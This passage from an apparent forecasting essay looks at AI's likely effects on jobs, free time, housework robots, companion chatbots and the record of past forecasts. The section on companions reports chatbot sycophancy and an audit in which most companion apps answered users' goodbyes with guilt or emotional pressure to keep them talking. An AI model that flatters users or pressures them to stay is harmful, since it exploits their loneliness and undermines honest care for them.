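The law would slow the loss of jobs to automation more in some occupations than in others. About a fifth of American workers need a license. A rule that only a licensed accountant may sign an audit keeps some accountants in work, but fewer than before, because one accountant with good software can sign five times as many audits. Rules that require a person to be present, such as limits on how many children a nursery worker may look after, protect jobs much better.

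Governments can also help employers cut hours instead of jobs. When the pandemic hit in 2020, Germany paid part of the wages of about 6 million people whose employers kept them on shorter hours. German unemployment rose by little more than one percentage point, while the American rate rose by more than ten.

Income is the harder constraint, because most households can't afford to stop working, even when employers have little need for them. People who lose office jobs will take worse-paid ones rather than have no income, so pay would probably fall sharply before half of all work disappeared. Cash from the government would reduce that pressure, though less than many people assume. Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, and the recipients worked only about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. They knew the payments would end, and a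 permanent income might lead people to cut their hours more.

Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would spend the proceeds of AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services rather than rely on cash payments. He argues that workers get better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for them. People often prefer to deal with a person for these services, so the plan would not need to hold AI back artificially.

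Status also gives people a reason to keep working. An opinion piece in Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, cites the decline of American manufacturing as proof that work gives people purpose and identity as well as pay. Voters who feel this way are likely to demand jobs even if they are offered an income without one. They might accept shorter hours more easily, since a person who works 17 hours a week can still name an occupation.

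## What people do with free time and housework

AI could give people more free time by shortening the working day. Even if it doesn't, it could change how they spend their evenings and who does the housework. In 2025, sleep, leisure, paid work and household activities filled about 1,170 of the day's 1,440 minutes. An extra hour of leisure would mean halving household activities, cutting paid work by nearly a third or sleeping an hour less. Entertainment companies face the same limit. PPC Land (2026) points out that unless total viewing time rises, one video service can grow only by taking viewing time from another.

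### Where gained time goes

What people without jobs do now is one guide to what people would do with more time. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025 to show how many more or fewer minutes a day adults without jobs spent on each activity than adults with jobs.

| Activity | No children at home | Men living with children | Women living with children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | −319 | −329 | −311 |
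| All leisure and sports | +167 | +189 | +61 |
| Television (part of leisure) | +121 | +89 | +30 |
| Socializing (part of leisure) | +9 | +17 | +4 |
| Sports and exercise (part of leisure) | +1 | +18 | +1 |
| Household activities | +61 | +22 | +95 |
| Caring for household members | 0 | +33 | +53 |
| Sleep | +32 | +68 | +38 |

Among adults living with children, jobless men have over three hours more leisure than men with jobs, while jobless women have one hour more and do much more housework and care.

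If half of all paid work disappeared, people would have 100 more minutes a day for other things. If they used that time as jobless adults without children do, they would watch 38 more minutes of television. They would also spend 19 more minutes on household activities, 10 more sleeping and 3 more socializing, and would exercise about as much as they do now.

These comparisons are between different people, and many of those without jobs are retired or ill. Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis avoided this problem by comparing American states where the 2007–2009 recession was more or less severe. They found the same broad pattern, with about half of the lost working time going to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30 percent going to housework.

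People seem to spend most of the free time they gain in retirement watching television. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026), people aged 65 and over have 114 more minutes of leisure a day than people aged 55 to 64. They spend 74 of those minutes on television and 19 on reading. They also exercise for 4 minutes more and socialize for 6 minutes less. The retirees of 2036 probably won't play games much, since people now aged 55 to 64 play for only 8 minutes a day.

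Jungmin Lee, Daiji Kawaguchi and Daniel Hamermesh found that when Japan and South Korea shortened their standard working weeks by law, workers used the extra time for leisure and personal care and hardly any of it for chores.

### Young men and better games

Better entertainment could also lead people to work less. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) compares the time diaries of American men aged 21 to 30 in 2004–2007 and 2014–2017. Their working time fell by 1.8 hours a week and their leisure rose by 2.3. Time spent on games and other leisure computer use rose from 3.3 to 6.1 hours a week, which is more than the whole increase in leisure. Television watching fell by 1.6 hours, and socializing barely changed. Among young men without jobs, computer leisure rose from 5.4 to 12 hours a week.

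It is hard to tell whether men played more because they had less work or worked less because the games had improved. Aguiar and colleagues compared groups of workers whose leisure changed by different amounts, depending on how their region and industry were doing. When young men's leisure rose by 1 percent, their computer time rose by about 2.5 percent. On that basis, extra free time explains a little over a third of the growth in computer leisure, and better technology explains the rest. They estimate that better technology cut young men's working hours by about 2 percent, nearly half of the fall recorded in the diaries.

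That estimate assumes, among other things, that men in the groups with more free time weren't already keener on games. The effect also seems limited to young men, since men aged 31 to 55 spent no more time on computer leisure in 2014–2017 than ten years earlier.

Even if AI entertainment had the same effect on every worker, average paid work would fall by only about 4 minutes a day. Games would have to be much more attractive than anything in this evidence to make most people stop working.

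### Chosen and forced free time

How people come by their free time can affect how much they enjoy it. In a 2010 study, Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans to go through the previous day and rate how they had felt. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed the same activities less. But their days were about as pleasant on average, because while the employed were at work, the unemployed were doing things that people generally enjoy more.

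Clemens Hetschko, Knabe and Ronnie Schöb later tracked long-term unemployed Germans as they retired. The retirees' life satisfaction rose markedly, although their days changed little. This is probably because nobody expects a retired person to have a job.

How much people enjoy free time also depends on who else is free. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found that unemployed Americans cheer up at weekends about as much as workers do, largely because they can see family and friends. A shared day off would therefore probably make people happier than layoffs that cut the same number of working hours, even if average free time in time-diary surveys were the same.

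### New entertainment in the same hours

AI can change people's leisure without giving them more of it. Television has already changed in a similar way. People watch about as much as they did in 2016, but they get the programs from different sources. Streaming made up 48.6 percent of American television viewing in May 2026, and YouTube alone made up 13.8 percent, according to Nielsen figures in PPC Land.

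Music is the clearest case of AI supply exceeding demand. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer reported receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34 percent of new uploads. By January 2026 the number had passed 60,000. But these tracks accounted for only about 0.5 percent of listening in 2025, and Deezer judged that most of that was fraud, with automated accounts playing songs to collect royalties.

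In a survey that Deezer commissioned from the pollster Ipsos, 9,000 people in eight countries listened to three tracks, and 97 percent couldn't correctly tell which were AI-made. This suggests that quality isn't the obvious obstacle to people listening to AI music. About half said being unable to tell made them uncomfortable, and 80 percent wanted AI-made music to be clearly labeled.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found the same split with poetry in 2024. Ordinary readers couldn't distinguish AI poems from those of famous poets and tended to rate the AI ones higher, but they gave lower ratings when told that a poem was by AI. People seem to object more to the idea of AI-made work than to the work itself, so their acceptance may depend on whether they know AI made it.

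People will often get AI-generated entertainment without asking for it. The video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in 2025, and 104 of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it were AI-generated. On Steam, the largest store for computer games, developers disclosed some use of generative AI in about a fifth of the games released in the first half of 2025, frequently for artwork. Players still experience these as ordinary games. Systems that generate a world as someone walks through it, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, would offer something new, but in 2025 Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes.

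Conversation as entertainment was also rare on the most popular chatbot. A 2025 study of ChatGPT by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard found that more than 70 percent of messages had nothing to do with work, but only 0.4 percent were for games or role play. Most people wanted advice, information or help with writing. (AI companions attract a different kind of use.)

AI agents that plan trips and shop could free a little time for leisure. Buying consumer goods takes 18 minutes of the average American day, and household management, such as paperwork and planning parties, takes 10. If agents did half of this for half of all adults, the average adult would save 7 minutes a day. Some people would keep doing these tasks themselves because they enjoy them, such as looking through hotels for a holiday.

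### What home robots can do in 2026

Robot vacuums are already an ordinary product. One Chinese company, Dreame, shipped 1.5 million in a single quarter, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*. Humanoid robots, which could in principle do many chores, are still rare. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a robotics founder's estimate that customers had installed about 20,000 worldwide in 2025. Only a few thousand were actually working, and most of the rest were for entertainment.

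*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, assessed what the best robots could do in the home. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom were closest to practical use. One company's robots folded T-shirts and shorts successfully 95 percent of the time, and harder items like jeans 75 percent. No robot could clean a whole kitchen, and none had made pasta or a salad. Robots took two to ten times as long as people, but this matters little if the owner is out.

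Progress since then has been quick. In September 2026 the American company Figure published results from tests in 30 homes that were new to its robots. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed, or fold towels and put them away. They finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, versus 9 percent for a similar system that had not been trained on the company's recordings of human behavior, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

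These results are more informative than a polished demonstration such as Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, in which two robots tidy a bedroom in under two minutes. With a 56 percent success rate per chore, a robot given three chores a day would complete all three on only 18 percent of days (0.56³), if each success is independent of the others. To complete all three on 90 percent of days, it would need a success rate of about 97 percent per chore. Figure's robot is not yet on sale to consumers, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

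1X's NEO is the humanoid robot closest to reaching ordinary homes. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a price of $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X aimed to build 10,000 in its factory's first year and said preorders filled that capacity within five days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. A preorder requires only a refundable $200 deposit, so some customers may never pay the rest. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the company planned its first deliveries to private customers for the end of 2026.

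For its first owners, NEO will do only basic tasks by itself. For anything else, they can book a 1X employee to steer it remotely through a virtual-reality headset. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was controlling every movement, so in this mode a human still does the housework, slowly and from another building.

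Tesla's humanoid is further off. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the delay is due to problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI. Fung, in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, writes that no robot can yet reliably do all the steps of laundry, from sorting the basket to hanging, folding and ironing.

### How much housework robots could do by 2036

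How much housework robots take over by 2036 depends on how much of it they can do and how many homes have one. Nobody knows either number, so the shares below are assumptions for a moderate and an optimistic case.

| Activity | Minutes a day in 2025 | Robot does, moderate case | Robot does, optimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, laundry and other housework | 34 | 60% (20 min) | 85% (29 min) |
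| Cooking and washing up | 43 | 25% (11 min) | 60% (26 min) |
| Lawn and garden | 11 | 50% (6 min) | 80% (9 min) |
| Household management | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pets, repairs, cars and the rest | 22 | 0 | 20% (4 min) |
| Total | 119 | 37 min | 68 min |

These estimates assume that a robot saves no time on household management, because that is a job for software. Owners would also have to instruct the robot and correct its mistakes. If that takes 7 minutes a day, each person in a home with a robot would save 30 minutes a day in the moderate case and 61 in the optimistic one.

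For ownership, suppose companies sell 10,000 home robots in the first year and sales double every year after that. Over ten years they would sell

10,000 × (2^10 − 1) = 10.2 million

Even if all of these went to American homes and still worked, only about 8 percent of households would have one. The average saving across the population would be 30 × 0.08, or 2.4 minutes a day.

In the optimistic case, 40 percent of households own a robot, which gives 61 × 0.4, or 24 minutes. To reach that share from the same start, sales would have to multiply by almost two and a half every year for a decade. In the final year, Americans would buy about 32 million robots, roughly twice the number of new cars and light trucks they buy now. That could happen if robots build most of the robots, but it is a lot to expect by 2036.

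Price may be less of a problem than reliability. NEO costs $499 a month, or about $16 a day. If it saved two adults 30 minutes each a day, they would be paying about $16 for an hour of housework, which many families could justify.

Renting could also bring robots into homes faster than ownership. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a cleaning service. If each of the 10 million robots served three homes as well as it would serve one, the average saving would be about 7 minutes.

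People may not keep all of that time, since they could raise their standards of cleanliness, as they did with the washing machine. But even if every saved minute went to leisure, reallocated minutes would stay at 32 in the moderate case, because the savings would only undo part of the rise in time spent on household activities since 2016. In the optimistic case, they would reach 46, just enough to count as a large change.

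### Would an evening in 2036 need explaining?

If robots put away the dishes in most homes, a visitor from 2016 would certainly need an explanation. At 8 percent ownership, the visitor might hear about these robots but never see one. Even in the optimistic case, most households don't have one.

Entertainment could change faster than housework, because it needs no new machine. AI will probably help make most of what people watch and listen to by 2036, but that alone wouldn't puzzle a visitor from 2016, any more than computer effects in a film would. An evening at home would look strange to them if most viewers were asking for films about their own street and arguing with the characters. That is technically plausible within ten years, but figures on AI music and role play so far show little sign that most people want it.

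If no jobs are lost, leisure in 2036 will probably still resemble leisure in 2016, with television, or something very like it, taking up the most time. The most likely way for this forecast to be wrong is that people come to prefer talking to an AI over watching a screen. Americans spend over four times as long on television as on socializing, so if they spent a quarter of their viewing time talking to an AI instead, they would on average spend more time with it than with friends and family.

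## Friendship, love and AI companions

If people started spending their evenings talking to an AI, they might spend less time with friends and partners as well as less time watching television. The basic facts of private life usually change slowly, so a sudden drop in time spent with other people should be easy to spot in the statistics.

### Marriage, births and friends since 2006

The marriage rates in the first row of the table come from *Provisional number of marriages and marriage rate* and *Marriage and Divorce*, both published by the CDC, the national public health agency. The second row comes from a family research center in Ohio (NCFMR, 2025). *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026) gives the birth rate for 2025 and its fall since 2007. The count of people living alone comes from the Census Bureau.

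| Measure, United States | Around 2006 | 2016 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriages per 1,000 people | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.1 (2023) |
| People who married, per 1,000 unmarried people | 37.5 (2008) | 33.6 | 32.9 (2024) |
| Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 | 69 (2007) | 62 | 53.1 (2025) |
| Households with only one person | 27% | 28% | 29% (2024) |

The two marriage series show different trends since 2016. Registered marriages fell by 9 percent between 2016 and 2023, while the census survey behind the second row shows slightly more people marrying. The marriage rate among people who are free to marry may have barely changed.

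Births have changed the most, falling 14 percent between 2016 and 2025. The average woman would have 1.57 children at 2025 rates, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation published in To Vima, compared with about 1.8 at 2016 rates. In 2025, women aged 35 to 39 had a higher birth rate than women aged 20 to 24, which was not yet true in 2024.

The number of close friends people have is harder to track, because pollsters have rarely asked about it the same way twice. In a 2021 poll by the Survey Center on American Life, 12 percent of Americans had no close friends, up from 3 percent in a 1990 Gallup poll. Pew put the figure at 8 percent in 2023. Gallup interviewed people by telephone, and people are probably more willing to admit on a web form that they have no friends, so part of the rise may not be real. None of these polls gives a figure for 2006 or 2016.

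Chatbots can't have caused much of this, since few people used them before 2023. The birth rate has been falling since 2007, so an even lower rate in 2036 would not by itself be evidence that AI is keeping people apart.

### How many people use AI companions

Estimates of how many people use AI companions range from 2 percent to 72 percent, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classifies 27 percent of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users." Its definition includes anyone who has used a chatbot for their own amusement in the past six months, as 66 percent of the group had. Only 20 percent of the group had used one for companionship when lonely, and 9 percent for romantic chat.

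Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) separates emotional support from companionship and reports much lower figures. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,028 adults in Britain about companionship, social interaction and emotional support together.

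The highest figure comes from a 2025 survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a children's media group. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also cites this survey, which counted teenagers who had tried a companion even once. The most common reason for using one was entertainment. Pew instead asked teenagers about particular purposes, according to *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026).

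| Who | What they use AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US teenagers (Common Sense Media) | Have ever tried an AI companion | 72% |
| US teenagers (Common Sense Media) | Use one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| US teenagers (Pew) | Casual conversation | 16% |
| US teenagers (Pew) | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| British adults | Company, social interaction or support, past year | 33% |
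| British adults | The same, daily | 4% |
| US adults online (Elon) | Any of seven personal uses, including fun | 27% |
| US adults online (Elon) | Companionship when lonely | 5% |
| US adults online (Elon) | Romantic chat | 2% |
| US adults (Pew) | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| US adults (Pew) | Companionship | 4% |

Wording changes the results even within one survey. In the Elon survey, 20 percent of the "companion users" had turned to AI for companionship when lonely, but 38 percent agreed that they sometimes chat with it "just to feel less alone," which is easier to say yes to.

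Daily use is the most useful figure for a forecast. Only 36 percent of Elon's companion users used a chatbot every day for any purpose. These daily users make up 10 percent of online adults, so the share who use one every day for company must be lower.

Almost a third of the Elon group, or 8 percent of online adults, considered their AI a friend. But when asked whom they would rather talk to, 59 percent chose friends and family and 11 percent chose AI.

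### Why a companion might replace friends

A chatbot is available at any hour and needs no favours in return. That is a real advantage for someone who finds people tiring or frightening. But friendships take effort, and people may put less into them if they can get some of the same comfort more easily from a chatbot.

Flattery could do damage that is harder to notice. If someone quarrels with their sister, a friend might tell them they were wrong, but a chatbot is more likely to take their side, and they may never apologize. In the Elon survey, 35 percent of companion users thought their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this comes from training, because companies adjust their models to please people in short conversations, where warmth and praise are most welcome.

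Some companies also try to keep users talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites an audit of six major companion apps. In five of them, the chatbot responded to a goodbye with emotional pressure, such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss, which made people stay longer.

A chatbot's memory seems to matter less than one might expect. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on all their earlier conversations and gave others one that could not. People easily noticed the difference, but it had little effect on how attached they became.

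A companion can also help people deal with each other. About half of the Elon group turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and about half find it at least moderately helpful in handling social situations, though these are users' own judgments. A shy person could rehearse asking a colleague out and make mistakes without embarrassment, but none of the trials described below tested whether rehearsal leads to more friends or dates.

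The effect of chatbots on friendship depends a lot on what people would otherwise be doing. An hour spent talking to a chatbot instead of watching television takes no time away from friends, but an hour taken from a regular evening out is time that both the user and the friend lose together.

### What the trials found

Chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short run. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to an AI companion for about 15 minutes, and in one study they repeated this over a week. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) attributes the benefit mainly to people feeling heard. The companion helped about as much as talking to another person, according to a seminar summary, Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*.

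A later trial ran longer and found a different result. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three activities for two weeks: texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9 percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

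These results conflict less than they seem to, because De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt right around each conversation, while Li and colleagues used a general loneliness scale at the start and end. In the student trial, the chatbot also improved people's mood on the day, but these improvements didn't accumulate. Both findings fit what Yutong Zhang calls a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*.

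Li's explanation is that people also need to give support. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. This is plausible, but new students are also surrounded by potential friends, and a text from one of them can lead to meeting for lunch. Dunn points out that a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

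Three longer trials found no clear effect on loneliness in either direction:

- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Loneliness and relationships came out the same in both groups. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported bigger effects on their relationships, but that was not something the experiment assigned at random.
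- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a joint trial by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. It made no significant difference whether they typed or spoke, or whether they talked about personal matters. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than not having one.
- Kirk and colleagues had their 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a version that behaved like a would-be friend, with jokes and confidences, and others a cold and formal one. The friendly version did nothing measurable for their emotional or social health.

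The British trial has the best evidence on dependence. At first, people rated the friendly version 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4. Over the same weeks, they became sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who liked the AI less over time but wanted it more, a pattern familiar from addiction. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one for every 11.

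That is a warning sign, but feeling a little sad at the end of a month-long study is much milder than being unable to stop. In the Replika trial, people were more likely to keep up the word games afterward than the chatbot.

### Longer studies of people who chose to use them

Trials last weeks, but a forecast for 2036 depends on the effects of years of use. The longer studies follow people who chose how much to use a chatbot, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

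Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being, but the links were weak. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and one standard deviation more time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in a single user.

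The study also measured chatbot use and socializing at the same time, so people may have turned to the app because they were already seeing less of their friends. And 63 percent of the original group had dropped out, possibly including people who had found other things they preferred to do.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, which made it easier to tell whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. People who felt more isolated than usual tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. But on a broader measure of social connection, only the link from loneliness to later chatbot use held up, and Folk and Dunn urge caution about the findings.

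Lonely people seem to seek out chatbots, and chatbots don't seem to cure their loneliness. It is less certain that chatbots make it worse. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on loneliness and dependence, but that would be true whether the chatbot caused these problems or people who already had them used it more.

### Laws, lawsuits and company policy

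Most limits so far concern minors, and most followed a death. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. Other families brought similar cases. In November 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations, and in January 2026 it and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several of the lawsuits. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it.

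California's law on companion chatbots took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must tell users they know to be minors to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

These measures may prevent some tragedies, but they won't do much to stop the wider habit of using AI for companionship. A reminder every three hours doesn't affect someone who chats for twenty minutes before bed. Rules at a single company have even less effect, because most people don't use a dedicated companion app. Among adults in the Elon survey who used AI for companionship, 83 percent had used ChatGPT and only 8 percent Character.AI.

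Competition pushes the other way. Elon Musk's xAI added a flirtatious animated companion to its chatbot in July 2025. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model that August, users who had grown attached to it protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones behaved more like would-be friends, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

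Stigma may deter people from using AI companions more than the law does. In a June 2026 survey, 39 percent of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19 percent thought the opposite, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that adults under 30 are the most likely to get emotional support from chatbots, yet 49 percent of them expected harm. Some people who use a companion probably don't admit it to pollsters.

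But stigma can fade within a decade. In 2005, 44 percent of American internet users considered online dating a good way to meet people, and by 2013, 59 percent did. Online dating had an advantage over AI companions because couples could go to parties together without telling anyone how they met.

### What forecasters expect

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked experts what share of American adults would use AI for companionship daily. The median expert expected 15 percent by 2030, about two and a half times the share at the time, and 30 percent by 2040. A straight line between those two figures gives 24 percent in 2036.

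Rising from 6 percent to 15 percent by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 18 percent a year. That is possible, but there is little evidence of growth. Between 26 and 30 percent of Folk and Dunn's participants used chatbots socially in each round of the survey, and how often they did so didn't change significantly over the year, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

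The panel is more pessimistic about AI's effect on people's relationships with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 68.4 percent of experts expect AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, as do 66.7 percent of the public and 50.9 percent of superforecasters.

These answers show the direction but not the size of the change forecasters expect, so one who expects people to become slightly more awkward on first dates counts the same as one who expects friendship to collapse. So far, most Americans don't report even mild harm. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, respondents said most often that chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships.

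### How many people would make it a transformation

Nearly everyone has friends or family, so for AI to change this part of life for most people, more than half of adults would have to turn to it regularly for company. The experts' forecast implies that about a quarter will in 2036.

Asking an AI for advice about other people could reach that level sooner. According to the Elon survey, about 14 percent of online adults do this now, so the share would have to more than triple. But most people already have access to a chatbot, and asking one how to word a difficult message carries less stigma than calling it a friend.

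AI partners are further from becoming ordinary. Romantic use is currently 2 percent and would have to grow more than tenfold to become as common as meeting online, which is how 39 percent of new heterosexual couples met in 2017.

A much smaller share could still show up in the national figures. During the pandemic, the number of people marrying fell from 32.1 per 1,000 unmarried people in 2019 to 29.3 in 2020 and 2021. AI companions would cause an equally large fall if one in 11 people who would otherwise have married stayed single because of them. Demographers would argue about the cause for years, and weddings would still be common, as they were in 2016.

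Young adults are the most likely exception. One in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, twice the rate for all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). If that ratio held while daily use for companionship rose to 24 percent overall, nearly half of adults under 30 would talk to an AI companion every day in 2036. The real figure should be lower, because the gap between age groups will probably narrow as the habit spreads, but young adults are still much closer to the threshold than their parents are.

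## How well past ten-year forecasts have done

Experts' forecasts imply that about a quarter of American adults will use an AI companion every day in 2036. One way to judge such a number is to check how forecasts made ten years ago turned out. In 2015 and 2016, futurists, executives and AI researchers published long lists of predictions with dates attached, and most of those dates have now arrived. These lists are better evidence than Keynes's famous failed prediction of a 15-hour work week, which is a single forecast from 1930.

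### What would be common by 2026

In August 2016 the futurist Thomas Frey listed 72 things and claimed that none existed yet but all would be common in ten years. Frey has since judged most of these predictions correct. That grading is generous, because many of the things counted as hits either already existed in 2016 or are still not common.

Some of the things Frey predicted already existed. Apple had let people pay with a fingerprint since 2014, Netflix had been recommending films for even longer, and the European Union adopted its data protection law four months before Frey predicted a privacy bill of rights. Others exist now but aren't common. Frey counts robotic bricklayers as a hit because some are operational, and virtual-reality sports because broadcasters offer them, though most fans still watch on an ordinary screen. Frey also counts best-selling books written by AI as a hit but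 doesn't name one.

Frey is stricter about transport, counting hyperloop trains in tubes and personal flying drones as misses and giving driverless cars partial credit. Shoes that come when their owner calls are also a miss. Frey thinks the AI predictions were too modest, because they included automatic recommendations and legal documents but not programs that write code, make realistic images or hold long conversations.

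In a larger exercise in March 2015, the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when 21 "tipping points" would arrive, and 816 replied. Its report *Deep Shift* (2015) gives the share who expected each one by 2025. The table adds the outcomes for ten of the 21.

| Tipping point | Expected it by 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people have free, unlimited storage | 91% | No. Google ended free unlimited photo storage in 2021 |
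| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 86% | No. Smart glasses sell in the millions, and billions of people wear glasses |
| An implantable mobile phone on sale | 82% | No |
| 5% of consumer products 3D-printed | 81% | No. The whole 3D-printing industry earns about 0.1% of what the world's factories produce |
| 90% of the population uses smartphones | 81% | Yes among US adults, no worldwide |
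| 90% of the population has regular internet access | 79% | No. About 74% of the world was online in 2025 |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78% | No. About one car in 100,000 |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76% | No |
| A government collects tax through a blockchain | 73% | Arguably. Ohio let businesses pay in bitcoin from 2018 |
| A city of over 50,000 people without traffic lights | 64% | Only by accident. Thimphu, in Bhutan, already had none in 2015 |

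Eight of the 21 tipping points require only a first case somewhere in the world. The other 13 require a large number or share, such as 10 percent of all glasses. Adding up the percentages for those 13 shows that the average respondent expected about ten of them by 2025. None has clearly come true worldwide. Two are hard to check, because nobody has counted the world's sensors and it is unclear whether "30% of corporate audits performed by AI" includes audits that an accountant still signs. Even if both came true, that would be only two of the 13.

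The executives' forecast for driverless cars missed by the widest margin. They expected a tenth of American vehicles to be driverless, which would be about 29 million, but Waymo had about 2,500 in late 2025. If its fleet doubled every 14 months, as its rides have been doing, it would reach 29 million in about 2041.

None of the 21 tipping points was about working from home, the biggest change in many office workers' days in those ten years.

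### Stanford's city of 2030

A panel of 17 researchers published a Stanford report in September 2016 on how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. Four years remain, but the transport forecast already looks doubtful. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Transportation (Annotated)*, wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace," and that people in cities would own fewer cars and live further from work. The panel's summary, AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), describes traffic jams and parking problems becoming obsolete. Around 8 or 9 percent of American households still have no car, much as in 2016.

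The panel also expected driverless cars to let commuters work or relax during the drive, which averaged 25 minutes each way for Americans (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2016). Many people did get that time back, but by working from home.

The forecasts about robots were more accurate. Stone and colleagues, in *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, thought that research on robot arms might reach the home around 2025. Robots were folding laundry in test homes by 2026, so the forecast was only slightly early. The panel also expected the cost and difficulty of building reliable hardware to restrict robots to narrow jobs, and nearly every robot that people own is still limited to such jobs.

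The panel expected too little of AI itself. It described a field in which every application needed years of research and its own careful construction, which was accurate in 2016. Ten years later, people use a single chatbot to draft letters, write programs and ask about a rash. The panel also thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely any time soon, according to KDnuggets' *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). That judgment has held up better, since today's agents may work for days but mostly on goals that people give them.

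Other forecasters were bolder about cars. Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* took its title from one of several predictions circulating in the late 2010s. Those cars would have had to drive themselves through construction sites and past police officers, and an engineer quoted in the article already warned that "the last 10 percent is pretty hard."

### Radiologists, truckers and the missing unemployment

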